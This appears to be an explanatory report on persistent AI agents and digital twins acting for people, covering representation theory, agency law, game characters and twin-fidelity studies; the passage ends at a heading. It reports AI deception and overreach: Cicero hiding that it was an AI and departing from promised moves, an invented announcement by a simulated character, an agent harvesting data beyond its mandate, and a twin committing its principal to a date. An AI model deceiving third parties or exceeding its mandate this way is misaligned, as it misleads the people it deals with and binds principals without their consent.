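# Representation, accountability and deception when lasting AI agents act for people and organisations

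## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as sending messages or buying goods. Many agents do one job and then stop running. A persistent agent keeps its name, memory and role across many interactions, often for months. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and anyone else who deals with it is a third party. In 2026, such agents answer employees in the style of their chief executive, take refund requests for an airline, and phone companies to dispute a bill. Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person who, by agreement, acts under another's control and can change the other's legal position. This report calls such a person a *legal agent* and uses "agent" alone for the software.

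### The parts of a persistent agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Two of the model's properties explain most of what engineers build around it. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the caller has to supply any earlier information again, and it samples each answer afresh, so the same question can get different replies. *Phronix*, a paper on agents for scientific computing (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the model supplies the capability, while reliability and memory have to come from the software loop around it.

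The model can also do nothing except write. To send an email, it writes a request to use an email tool, with the address and message, and another program, called the harness, carries out the request. A tool here is any piece of code the model can call by name. The harness runs in a cycle. The one used in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) first sets up the instructions and tools, then assembles the conversation so far and passes it to the model. If the model's reply asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the text has grown too long and needs condensing, and calls the model again. The cycle stops when the model replies with a finished answer.

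The standing instruction (engineers say "system prompt"), a text that the harness places before the conversation, gives an agent its particular identity. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people can run on their own machines. According to its *Agent runtime*, each agent has a folder of editable text files: one for persona, boundaries and tone, one for the name, one describing the user, one for operating instructions, and one for long-term memory. At the start of each new session, the program copies their contents into the standing instruction. It cuts large files short to save room, so an agent with a long memory file may start with only part of it, though it can open the file to read the rest.

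Ada, a persistent agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, is an extreme case of this. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes its design. Ada's identity consists of text given to an unaltered model: a specification document called the Card, a fixed sentence of identity sent with every call, memories retrieved from past sessions, and verbatim samples of earlier replies that show the right register. In principle, Ada's makers could therefore move the whole character to another company's model. It is less certain that the result would be the same Ada, because a different model may respond differently to the same text.

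Anyone who can write to the files, including the agent itself, can therefore change who the agent is. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a university research group's account of the agents it runs, describes them installing tools, fixing bugs and writing down what they learn. After some months, much of what steers such an agent may be text that its principal has never read.

The files also matter for the agent's *mandate*, meaning what the principal has allowed it to do and within what limits. A principal can set a limit in the standing instruction, such as "never agree to a price", or through the harness, which can withhold the payment tool. According to OpenClaw's documentation, notes about tools in the instruction file guide how the tools are used but do not affect which tools exist. A written limit works as far as the model follows it, while withholding a tool prevents its use even if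 the model ignores its instructions.

### Assistants, twins and organisational agents

The simplest kind of agent is the plain assistant, which does tasks for its user and does not resemble any particular person. Grok Bot is a current example. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reported in November that it phones businesses for paying subscribers, works through the menus, waits on hold, negotiates bills and books appointments. Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, each call includes a notice that it comes from a virtual assistant on the customer's behalf, and the customer may not switch that notice off. Grok Bot may keep memory, files and login details from one task to the next, so a plain assistant can also be persistent.

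A twin is a persistent agent modelled on a particular real person. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency issuer Circle, built one with Claude from his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications. He calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill", probably after the engineers' term for a document of instructions that a model follows for a type of task. He first used it as a drafting aid. *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that he then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can talk an idea through with it before bringing the idea to him. The twin began to represent him to others at that point, because until then only he had read its drafts.

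All of the 45 or more staff at Josh Bersin's research company have digital twins, which a product called Viven builds from their emails, meetings, messages and documents. In The Josh Bersin Company's *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025), Bersin describes asking the finance chief's twin about unpaid invoices and a co-founder's twin about tomorrow's priorities. Bersin is an enthusiast, and gives no measurement to support the claim that each twin "behaves like that person". Colleagues who use these twins know the original person and can check the answers. Strangers may be unable to do so, and Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, reports on the prospect of candidates sending a twin to a first job interview.

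An organisational agent speaks or acts in the name of an organisation. Air India's AI.g, for example, takes about 40,000 customer queries a day, covering more than 1,300 different questions, from booking changes to refund requests. A Microsoft article about the system reports a 97% success rate, on the basis that 3% of queries go on to a human. This way of counting is generous, because it would also count a traveller who gives up and closes the window as a success.

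The software alone does not determine which kind an agent belongs to. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the company's customer service advisers, who once clicked through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, now type a request to an AI system. Shoppers at two of the group's brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, also use AI to track orders and get answers. The AI is an assistant to the adviser, but it represents L'Oréal to the shopper. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes nearly the same division, listing personal agents, human digital twins and organisational systems as the settings to study next. Their difficulties are, respectively, maintaining a goal between requests, representing one person's judgment, and coordinating responsibilities across roles.

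### Standing for someone and acting for someone

The word "represent" covers two relations. A portrait represents its sitter by resembling her, while a lawyer represents a client by using authority the client has given, and need not resemble the client. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has a verb for each, *darstellen* for portraying and *vertreten* for acting in someone's place. In English, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called them "standing for" and "acting for" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967).

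Pitkin's book distinguishes four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains how to assess a representative under each. Descriptive and symbolic representation are both forms of standing for others. The test of descriptive representation is how accurately the representative resembles the people represented. Symbolic representation depends on what the representative means to those people, and the test is whether they accept the representative. Substantive representation is acting for others, and the test is whether the representative's actions serve their interests. The formalistic view concerns the arrangement itself, which consists of authorisation (how the representative came by the position) and accountability (whether those represented can punish the representative or obtain a response). Under this view, one can assess whether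 a representative holds the office and can lose it, but not how well the representative performs.

In software, either relation can exist without the other. The marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, "presented" at a board meeting he could not attend through a video of his avatar, an animated likeness. The video only stood for him, since a video cannot agree to anything. Grok Bot acts for its user on the phone to a broadband company without any likeness of the user. The Circle twin falls between these cases. Staff consult it to learn how Allaire would think about something, then take the matter to Allaire, so the decision apparently stays with him. The danger in a twin is that people can mistake a good likeness for authority, when it shows only that the agent had plenty of material to work from.

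*Fidelity* is how closely an agent's statements and choices match those its principal would make. It belongs with likeness, and mandate belongs with authorisation. But likeness is more complicated than Pitkin's phrase "standing for" suggests. The paper on constructivism argues that the phrase hides a third term, because a portrait always shows its subject *as* something. A twin made from podcasts and company memos shows Allaire as he is on the record. The encyclopedia lists "something that is left out" among the standard components of representation. For a twin, that would include whatever its subject says only in private or has only just decided.

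A close likeness also does not guarantee that people will accept an AI double. Adam Dorrell, head of the software company CustomerGauge, trained a double on about two million words of his own material and thought the result was like magic. He meant it to answer prospective buyers' questions, but it did not catch on. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his double, but they wanted to meet Shipley himself. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld holds that someone is a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one. On that account, Shipley's double did not represent him in those meetings, however good it was.

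Pitkin said little about accountability, and later writers have filled the gap. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, distinguishes accountability as explaining what one did and why from accountability as facing a penalty for doing wrong. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, though the explanation may not report what really led to the act. Penalties suit an agent less well, because they were designed for people with an office or an income to lose. Mansbridge also distinguishes keeping a representative in line by monitoring and punishment from choosing someone who already wants the same things as the principal. People who deploy AI agents lean heavily on the second method, using the persona file and the rules in place of a job interview. Mansbridge's condition for relying on choice is that the representative has reasons of its own to do what the principal wants, and a persona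 file does not establish that. If *accountability* is the duty to explain an act, to accept judgment on it and to put right the harm, somebody has to be able to do all three, and finding that person means looking to the people around the agent.

### Principal, agent and third party

When an AI agent acts for someone, three parties are involved: the principal, the agent and the third party the agent deals with. The principal gives the agent its mandate. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that operate inside their users' online accounts, calls the agent's authority derivative because the agent has no right of its own to be there, only the account holder's permission. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example of an agent overstepping by using its access to collect training data for the company that supplies its model. The agent deals with the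 third party directly, for instance by phone or chat. The principal and the third party may never communicate with each other, but their relationship matters most, because a customer who calls an airline's agent about a refund wants it from the airline.

The law of agency already governs people who act for others in dealings with third parties. However, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that this law assumes an agreement between two people who both consent, and software does not consent.

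There are two more roles outside the triangle: the developer, who builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, who puts it to work. One party can fill several roles. Air India's own team built AI.g, and the airline is also its deployer and principal. In Circle's case, Anthropic developed the model, Allaire made the twin, and the staff who consult it are the third parties, although they work for Allaire.

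An AI twin may portray someone other than its principal. The start-up Sensay plans to make AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a sort of consultant, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article. Such a twin would portray the former employee but act for the company. Bersin raises the same case and suggests that the employer owns what the employee made at work, though he adds that he is not a lawyer.

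A contract can specify in advance who bears the consequences of an agent's actions. Under the Grok Bot terms, the customer sets the permissions and spending limits and is "solely responsible" for everything the bot does, including acts the customer neither intended nor authorised. The provider is liable only where its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. The survey by Xu and colleagues says that when work is delegated, the agent itself "is accountable for the result". The two positions differ less in substance than in wording, because the survey is about checking an agent's output against its task, while the contract is about who pays. Neither settles what the person who picked up the phone can claim, since that person may not have signed anything.

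### A twin accepts a deadline

People often want an AI twin because their calendars are full. Sam Liang, chief executive of the transcription company Otter, said in Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) that he was double-booked and triple-booked, and he looked to Otter's own software for relief. Suppose an architect with the same problem sends her twin to a routine call. The client asks whether the drawings can be ready by 3 March. The twin says yes, and that afternoon the client books a builder.

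An AI twin can give an answer that is in character for the person it represents but that she would not have given herself. Suppose the twin works from two years of her emails, in which she almost always says yes to a particular client, so it says yes again. Her senior draughtsman resigned that morning, which the files don't mention, and she would not have agreed.

Whether the twin was allowed to say it is a separate question. Perhaps she told it to "discuss the schedule" without considering whether that included accepting a date. If she had written "do not commit to dates", the twin would have broken its mandate even if she would gladly have agreed to 3 March herself. It might also have stayed within its mandate and still made a promise she cannot keep, for example if she had let it accept any date more than a month away.

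What the client knew also matters. The call carried the architect's name and a voice close to hers. If he thought the twin was the architect, then as far as he could tell, he had her word. If he knew it was a twin, he might have asked for confirmation, or he might have assumed that she wouldn't send it to a meeting about dates unless it could discuss them. *Apparent authority* is the legal term for a power to bind a principal that rests on what the principal led others reasonably to believe. It depends on how the architect presented the twin to the client, so the instruction file, which he never saw, may not help her much.

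Somebody has to honour the date or pay for the idle builder. That could be the architect, her firm, or the company that sold her the twin, but if the company's terms resemble Grok Bot's, they already pass the risk back to her. To argue their case, any of them will need a record of what the twin said and the instructions it was running on that day, and the files may have changed since.

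## How these agents differ from characters in games

Video games are full of shopkeepers, guards and rivals that no player controls, known as non-player characters. For decades writers scripted their lines, and a player who asked the same question twice got the same answer. Some studios now let a language model produce the lines during play. In *Retail Mage*, players run a magical furniture shop and serve customers who respond to whatever the players do or say. Parvini (2024), in *Can AI make video games more immersive?*, quotes one of the game's makers, who has watched players flirt with the customers. Such a customer has much in common with the architect's twin, since each combines a written background with a model that produces the next sentence.

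### How a game character remembers

An early and influential example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 invented characters from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each character began as a one-paragraph description. In John Lin's, he is a pharmacist who loves to help people, and there are details about his wife, his son and what he thinks of the neighbours. The program stores each phrase of the paragraph as a memory, then logs in plain sentences whatever the character does or notices.

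The log soon grows too long for the model to read, so before each decision the program scores every memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program first rescales each memory's recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last used the memory, so it halves in about six game days. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is new. It gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program puts the highest-scoring memories into the text that the model reads. Two or three times a game day, it also has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stores those too.

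A hundred people then ranked the characters' interview answers by believability. The full design ranked above versions without some or all of these parts, and above answers that crowdworkers had written in character. John Lin is fictional, so nobody could check his answers against those of a real person.

When the researchers asked one agent, a café owner called Isabella, about a neighbour's election campaign, she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. She also rarely turned down suggestions for her Valentine's party, even when they didn't suit her, and eventually claimed an interest in English literature that she had picked up from the other agents. The researchers attributed this agreeableness to the model's training, which favours politeness and cooperation. These faults are only quirks in a game, but if the architect's twin had them, an invented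 detail like the announcement would be a false statement to a client, and its readiness to agree would explain how the builder came to be booked.

### Five differences

Game scholars call the boundary around a game the "magic circle". *Talk with Hybrid Agents* (Sun, 2024) explains that it marks off a time and place separate from ordinary life, which people enter voluntarily. Agents that act for real principals mostly deal with people who have not entered any such space. Five questions help distinguish these agents from game characters.

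Players of *Retail Mage* know that the shop is fictional. The architect's client may not have known that he was talking to a twin, but telling him would not have made the call fictional. Passengers who write to Air India's AI.g can know that it is software and still expect a real refund. Even philosophers who accept fictionalism, the view that an AI agent's beliefs and intentions are a useful make-believe, can agree that the refund is real.

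Agreeing to be misled is separate from knowing that something is fiction. Poker players accept bluffing even though the money is real, but their agreement doesn't extend to marked cards. The architect's client had not agreed to any deception.

Unlike a game character, an agent connected to outside tools can affect real people. A user of Smallville can set Isabella's stove on fire, and she will turn it off and start breakfast again. Park and colleagues point out that errors are unlikely to do harm in such a setting. The game engine may be all that keeps them harmless. When the model writes that Isabella invites Maria to a party, the engine updates the state of the town. If a programmer connects the same output to an email tool, a real person gets an invitation.

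A persistent agent for an airline or an architect is useful because it speaks for a real principal, which game characters don't do. The character John Lin can announce that he is voting for Sam Moore without committing any real pharmacy to a candidate. A studio is responsible for its game as a product and may owe buyers one that works, but the characters don't speak for the studio.

A scripted guard in a game could only say what a writer had decided. Now designers supply a character's motives and background, and the model improvises the lines. Sun observes that authors can no longer keep control of what such characters say. An airline is in much the same position with its customer agent, so authorship distinguishes these agents from game characters less well than it once did. They still differ in where the background comes from, which may be a writer's imagination or a living person's emails,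 and in whether anybody has to stand by what was said.

### From invented people to real ones

Research on invented characters has continued alongside work on real people. *Infected Smallville* (2025) used a newer model in the same town to study how the threat of disease changes the way characters socialise. The answers to all five questions were the same as in 2023, so a better model alone does not make an agent more than a game character.

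Park and colleagues imagined a use outside games, in which software learns the habits of a woman called Sal, brews her coffee and helps get her children ready for school. Sal comes from a well-known vignette about the future of computing, but a product built this way would have a real user, and its mistakes would affect that person at home.

The research moved to real people in smaller steps. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults, using two-hour interviews with each as one of their main sources. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses archived public interviews instead of new ones. Of the five points, only the source of the lines changed. The background now came from the person's own words, so a simulated answer can be wrong about someone. The people in these studies had not appointed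 anyone to speak for them, and the answers went to researchers who knew they were simulated.

The other points changed when agents were deployed. Allaire's twin at Circle has a principal and is used in real work, though the employees who consult it know it is a twin. The architect's twin went further on every count, because an outsider spent money based on what it said and may have believed he was talking to her.

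### Cicero and the limits of agreeing to be deceived

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn, then submit their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, and betrayal is an ordinary part of play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero, an AI system built at Meta, played 40 games in an online league and had an average score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

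Cicero won with a design that mostly discouraged lying. A planning program predicted what everyone would do and picked Cicero's moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit those moves. For the current turn, the model based its messages on the move Cicero actually planned to make. The team calls the dialogue "largely honest" but acknowledges that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

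Two parts of the design left room for misleading people all the same. A filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Cicero also revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could drop a move that it had already promised. It chose its final move *a* to maximise

*u*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*)

where *u* is the expected value of the move and *τ* is the probability that a human player would make it after the same conversation. The constant λ sets how much the conversation counts. The team gave it a lower value here (0.003) than in predicting the other players' moves, which left Cicero freer to depart from what it had discussed than it expected its allies to be. Diplomacy players accept this from each other. A purchasing agent with the same setting would be a menace to suppliers.

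The plainer deception was that nobody told Cicero's opponents they were facing an AI in that particular game, though the website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected players who knew it was an AI to treat it differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

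That second reason is sensible experimental design, but it is also evidence that the players had not agreed to everything. The team withheld a fact because players would have acted on it. People who join a game of Diplomacy accept that an ally may be planning to betray them. It is much less clear that they accept that the ally may be a concealed machine, and the general notice on the website only partly addresses this doubt.

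Still, little of this reached beyond the game. Cicero played Austria or France, and nobody took its offers as coming from Meta. Its opponents stood to lose a league position and a couple of hours. But when the team wanted to publish the conversations outside the game, it told everyone about Cicero and asked the players for consent.

### Musicians and athletes as game characters

The rock band No Doubt agreed to appear in *Band Hero*, a game in which players pretend to perform popular songs. The band's contract with the publisher, Activision, allowed the game to use up to three of its songs and gave the band approval over how its members' likenesses appeared. Activision spent a day recording the members' movements in a studio. About two weeks before release, they learned that players could unlock their avatars and make them perform any song in the game. The avatar of Gwen Stefani, the band's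 singer, could sing in a man's voice. Activision had hired actors to impersonate the band for the additional songs.

The band sued, partly under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. Activision replied that the game was protected speech. Willhite (2011), in *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc.*, applied California's test, under which a work is protected if it adds enough creative material to become more than a likeness. Activision argued that the game passed because the avatars sang in outer space and performed songs the band would never have chosen. The court disagreed, because the avatars were still exact copies of the musicians doing what had made them famous. It also let the band pursue a claim that the public would think the band had approved all this. A concurring judge would have started from the contract instead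 and asked only what the band had permitted, which is close to asking whether an agent kept to its mandate.

Samuel Keller, a college quarterback, had signed no such contract with Electronic Arts. The company's football game included a quarterback with his number, height, weight, hair and throwing hand, though it left his name off the jersey and changed his home town. A federal appeals court let his claim go ahead by two votes to one. Bybee (2013) wrote in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* that the right of publicity protects the celebrity rather than the consumer, so it did not matter that buyers were unlikely to think Keller had endorsed the game. The dissenting judge thought that the game's creative elements outweighed its use of the athletes, and worried about the ruling's effect on films and books about historical figures.

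Both rulings came early in the litigation, and neither settled what a company owed. Courts have also ruled for game companies. *Litigation Alert*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes a California case over Ulala, a space reporter allegedly modelled on the singer Kierin Kirby. The court found that Ulala had become a fanciful character in her own right and rejected Kirby's claim. A lower California court also sided with the maker of a game that used the likeness of Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama.

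The players of all these games knew they were playing. A character can therefore affect a real person's rights without deceiving anyone, at least where the game presents that person as themselves. In Pitkin's terms, the avatars stood for the musicians and athletes but did not act for them or anyone else. A twin that takes calls does both, so its deployer may face complaints from the person it copies as well as from the people it talks to.

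### Companions

Companion chatbots are the hardest case. Users of the app Replika talk to an AI partner or friend, often for months or years. In 2023 its maker added safeguards against erotic role play and changed the underlying model. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, write that the update reportedly devastated many users, one of whom compared it to a lobotomy. Sun records users complaining that their lover had lost all memory and left them. These are accounts of what users said, and they don't include how many suffered or for how long.

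By the five questions, Replika resembles a game in some ways. Its users generally know that the partner is software, they chose the arrangement, and the partner speaks for no outside principal. Their grief extended beyond the app, but that alone does not distinguish Replika from fiction, because readers weep over characters in novels too. The difference is that a company could alter something Replika's users had come to depend on without asking them, whereas a publisher cannot rewrite a character in copies of a novel already sold. Gabriel and colleagues describe the developer as a third party to every such relationship, with goals that may differ from the user's.

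This dependence can arise quickly. Before her thesis, Sun built a chatbot of the Chinese poet Li Bai that went offline to sleep whenever it was "drunk". Some of her friends became sad and kept sending messages asking when he would be back. They knew Sun had made the chatbot, and the character was still partly a game to them. Gabriel and colleagues raise the possibility of a companion that can buy its user presents. That would be harder to see as partly a game, because somebody has to pay for the presents.

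### When a character has left the game

These cases suggest that a character has left the game when someone outside the fiction relies on it, when it uses a real name or authority, or when money or rights are transferred. Any one of these is enough. A person relies on a character when they act, or hold back from acting, because they believe that what it says or does holds in ordinary life.

If a shopkeeper in a fantasy game promises a discount on a magic sword and then charges full price, the player loses some imaginary gold. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a reduced bereavement fare, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The same model could have made both promises in nearly the same words, but the airline's customer was buying a real ticket.

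If the studio lets its shopkeeper sell extra levels for real money, and he tells a player that she can return them for a refund within a month, he is acting as an organisational agent of the studio when he says so, even though he is still a game character. The test therefore applies to acts more than to characters, and one character can switch between the two roles within a minute. Sun studied characters that move between games and online communities, and found that they made for more meaningful interaction when they crossed the boundary openly.

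Using a real person's name raises the question of permission but doesn't settle it. A satire can use a politician's name without anyone thinking that the politician wrote the jokes, and the Noriega decision shows that courts can allow such uses. Permission matters more when the character speaks *as* the person, and more still when listeners could think that the person sent the character.

By this test, Smallville stayed entirely within the game. Cicero's moves and promises did too, although the players' conversations reached beyond it. The *Band Hero* avatars reached beyond the game because they used real names and put the band's rights at stake, and Replika did so when people began to arrange their lives around it. The architect's twin was never part of a game.

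### Players can come to harm too

This may be too lenient on game makers, because a character can harm players even when they know it is invented. Park and colleagues warn that users may grow attached to characters they know are programs. Brown and colleagues, writing about Cicero, note that a conversational program may learn to nudge the person it talks to towards some objective. In Diplomacy that objective is a move on the board, but they add that the same technique could be used to defraud someone of money.

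The objection is right about the harm, and it limits the test to showing where questions of representation begin, namely whom the character speaks for, what it may promise, and who must honour the promise. A maker's duties exist inside the game as well, so the test does not show where they begin. A player who accepts lies in the story has not accepted a character designed to keep her online until four in the morning. Park and colleagues propose safeguards for this situation that do not depend on principals. They want characters to disclose that they are software, and developers to stop them from doing things like returning a user's declaration of love. Cicero would have failed the disclosure rule, even though lying is part of the game it played.

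The objection also affects who counts as "outside the fiction". A player is inside it while she bargains for the sword. If the shopkeeper talks her into spending her rent money on add-ons, she is outside it, as a customer of the studio, and can complain as one.

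## How well a twin can stand in for a person

The architect's twin accepted the March deadline because two years of her emails suggested that she would. Researchers have mostly tested how often such guesses are right with surveys, which give them thousands of real answers to compare with the twins'. The same twins can look good or poor depending on the scoring method, so a published accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the twins were scored.

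### What goes into a twin

Park and colleagues based their simulations of American adults on two-hour interviews conducted by an AI interviewer they built. It followed a script from an existing research project, which included asking for the person's life story, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To create a twin, the researchers put a person's transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They used the same model for everyone, so these twins, like Ada, consist of text.

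Another method is to use questionnaires. For the public dataset Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. A third method is to watch what people do. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) describes a system called GUM that infers a model of someone from screen recordings and messages, and gives each inference a confidence level. The Viven twins at Josh Bersin's company draw on emails and meetings, so they are closer to this method than to an interview. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples so that its internal settings change.

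A twin seems to need less material than one might expect. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on a survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the transcripts to bullet points, which removed the person's way of talking, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

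### How researchers measure fidelity

A fair test uses *held-out* answers, which the person has given but the twin has not seen. Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and dropped 27 of its questions because they overlapped with the interview.

When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 79.5% of their answers, so it would be odd to expect a twin to match them more often than that. Researchers therefore often report *normalised accuracy*, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines as the twin's accuracy divided by the person's consistency on the same questions.

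Suppose a woman answers 100 survey questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. Her twin matches 68 of her original answers.

normalised accuracy = 68 / 80 = 85%

A program with no information about her could do the same task by always picking the most common answer in the population. If it matched 60 of her answers, its normalised accuracy would be 75%. The twin's information about her would then have added ten percentage points, but a customer who sees only the 85% might attribute the whole score to that information.

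The retest is not a strict ceiling, because a twin can in principle score above it. Someone who wavers on a yes-or-no question, and says yes 70% of the time, will agree with herself on two occasions only 58% of the time, but a twin that always says yes for her will be right 70% of the time. In practice twins have stayed below the retest figure, so this has made little difference so far.

A third measure is correlation across individuals. For a single question, it shows whether people who gave higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly and about 0 if the twins' answers do not reflect differences between people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how correlation differs from accuracy. Two people of similar age, income and politics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4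 out of 7. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, so accuracy is the same in both cases, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

### From 1,000 people to the larger studies

In the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, twins built from interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also reports correlations of 80% on personality tests and 66% on economic games. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a framework for research on AI copies of people, reports that twins given only a person's demographics scored about 70% on the survey. Using interviews therefore raised accuracy by roughly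 15 points.

The researchers have since rerun the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simple baselines. The last column below shows each score divided by the 79.5% retest figure.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
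| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The demographic twin does hardly better than predicting the most common answer for everybody. The fullest twin beats that baseline by more than 13 points, so it captures something about the individual. Park and colleagues confirmed this by comparing each twin with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. The fullest twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. Demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation more often than with the real person, 75% of the time compared with 61%.

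The extra information did not help when money was at stake, which is the study's most worrying result for twins that bargain or buy. Participants played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from the most information missed the person's choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 when the sample's average choice was used as the prediction for everyone. Across the games, the twins' choices were closer than real people's to those of a player who simply maximises earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is involved.

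Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographics and 0.734 for the model given no information about the person. Even random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins' and participants' answers across individuals averaged about 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

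The twins' errors also followed patterns. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they modelled, and they rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. They tended to answer every factual question correctly. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, although Park and colleagues found that the accuracy of their most detailed twins varied no more between such groups than people's own consistency did.

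*Identity from the Outside* calls the interview results the strongest evidence available on likeness to a particular person, but notes that the test was narrow. It did not include long conversations with the twins, judgments by people who knew the originals well, or observation over time, all of which a persistent agent faces at work.

### Why a twin can score well and miss the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show where most of the accuracy comes from. They split each answer into two parts:

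answer = average answer to the question + this person's deviation from it

A program that predicts the average answer for everybody is wrong by exactly the amount each person deviates from that average. Most deviations are modest, so its accuracy is high. On Twin-2K-500 this program reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. It also beat the AI's predictions in the three other datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. The comparison somewhat favours the program, which needs other people's answers to the same question, because a twin may have to answer specific questions that nobody else has been asked. Even so, a score of 89% is possible with almost no information about the person.

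Ahn and colleagues had asked participants some questions twice, so they could measure how stable the deviations were. About 61% of the variance in the deviations persisted over roughly four weeks, so they were not just noise that no twin could predict. Only a small part of this stable variance came from a general habit, such as giving high ratings to everything. The rest was specific to the question, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

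In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, giving twins more information helped a little. Twins given demographics explained 2.2% of the variation in people's deviations, and twins given the full record explained 4.4%. A standard statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to each question, explained 9% using the same records, so the records contained more useful information than the twins were using. Fine-tuning made the twins' answers as varied as real people's, but made the twins worse at matching the right person to the right answer. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar analysis of Twin-2K-500, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers added. It notes that the extra answers might have improved correlation, but that the sample was too small to show this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*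 (2026) likewise finds that models' predictions of a person's personality scores often stay close to their predictions for people in general, though GPT-4 is a partial exception.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the rerun by Park and colleagues, whose twins clearly beat the most common answer. Opus 5.5 may be better at the task than the models in the other studies, though Peng and colleagues got no improvement from moving to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, related topics that come up in a two-hour life story. Ahn and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data: twins recovered far more of the question-specific part on ten policy items than on the rest. After collecting the data for the rerun, three of its researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations, which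 is a reason for others to repeat the rerun.

If that explanation is right, a twin is most reliable on questions close to those its subject has already answered. The architect's emails show her usual attitude to deadlines, but twins mostly fail to predict answers that depend on the specific question, such as whether she would accept this date for this client in a week when her senior draughtsman has left.

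### Reaching the same outcome

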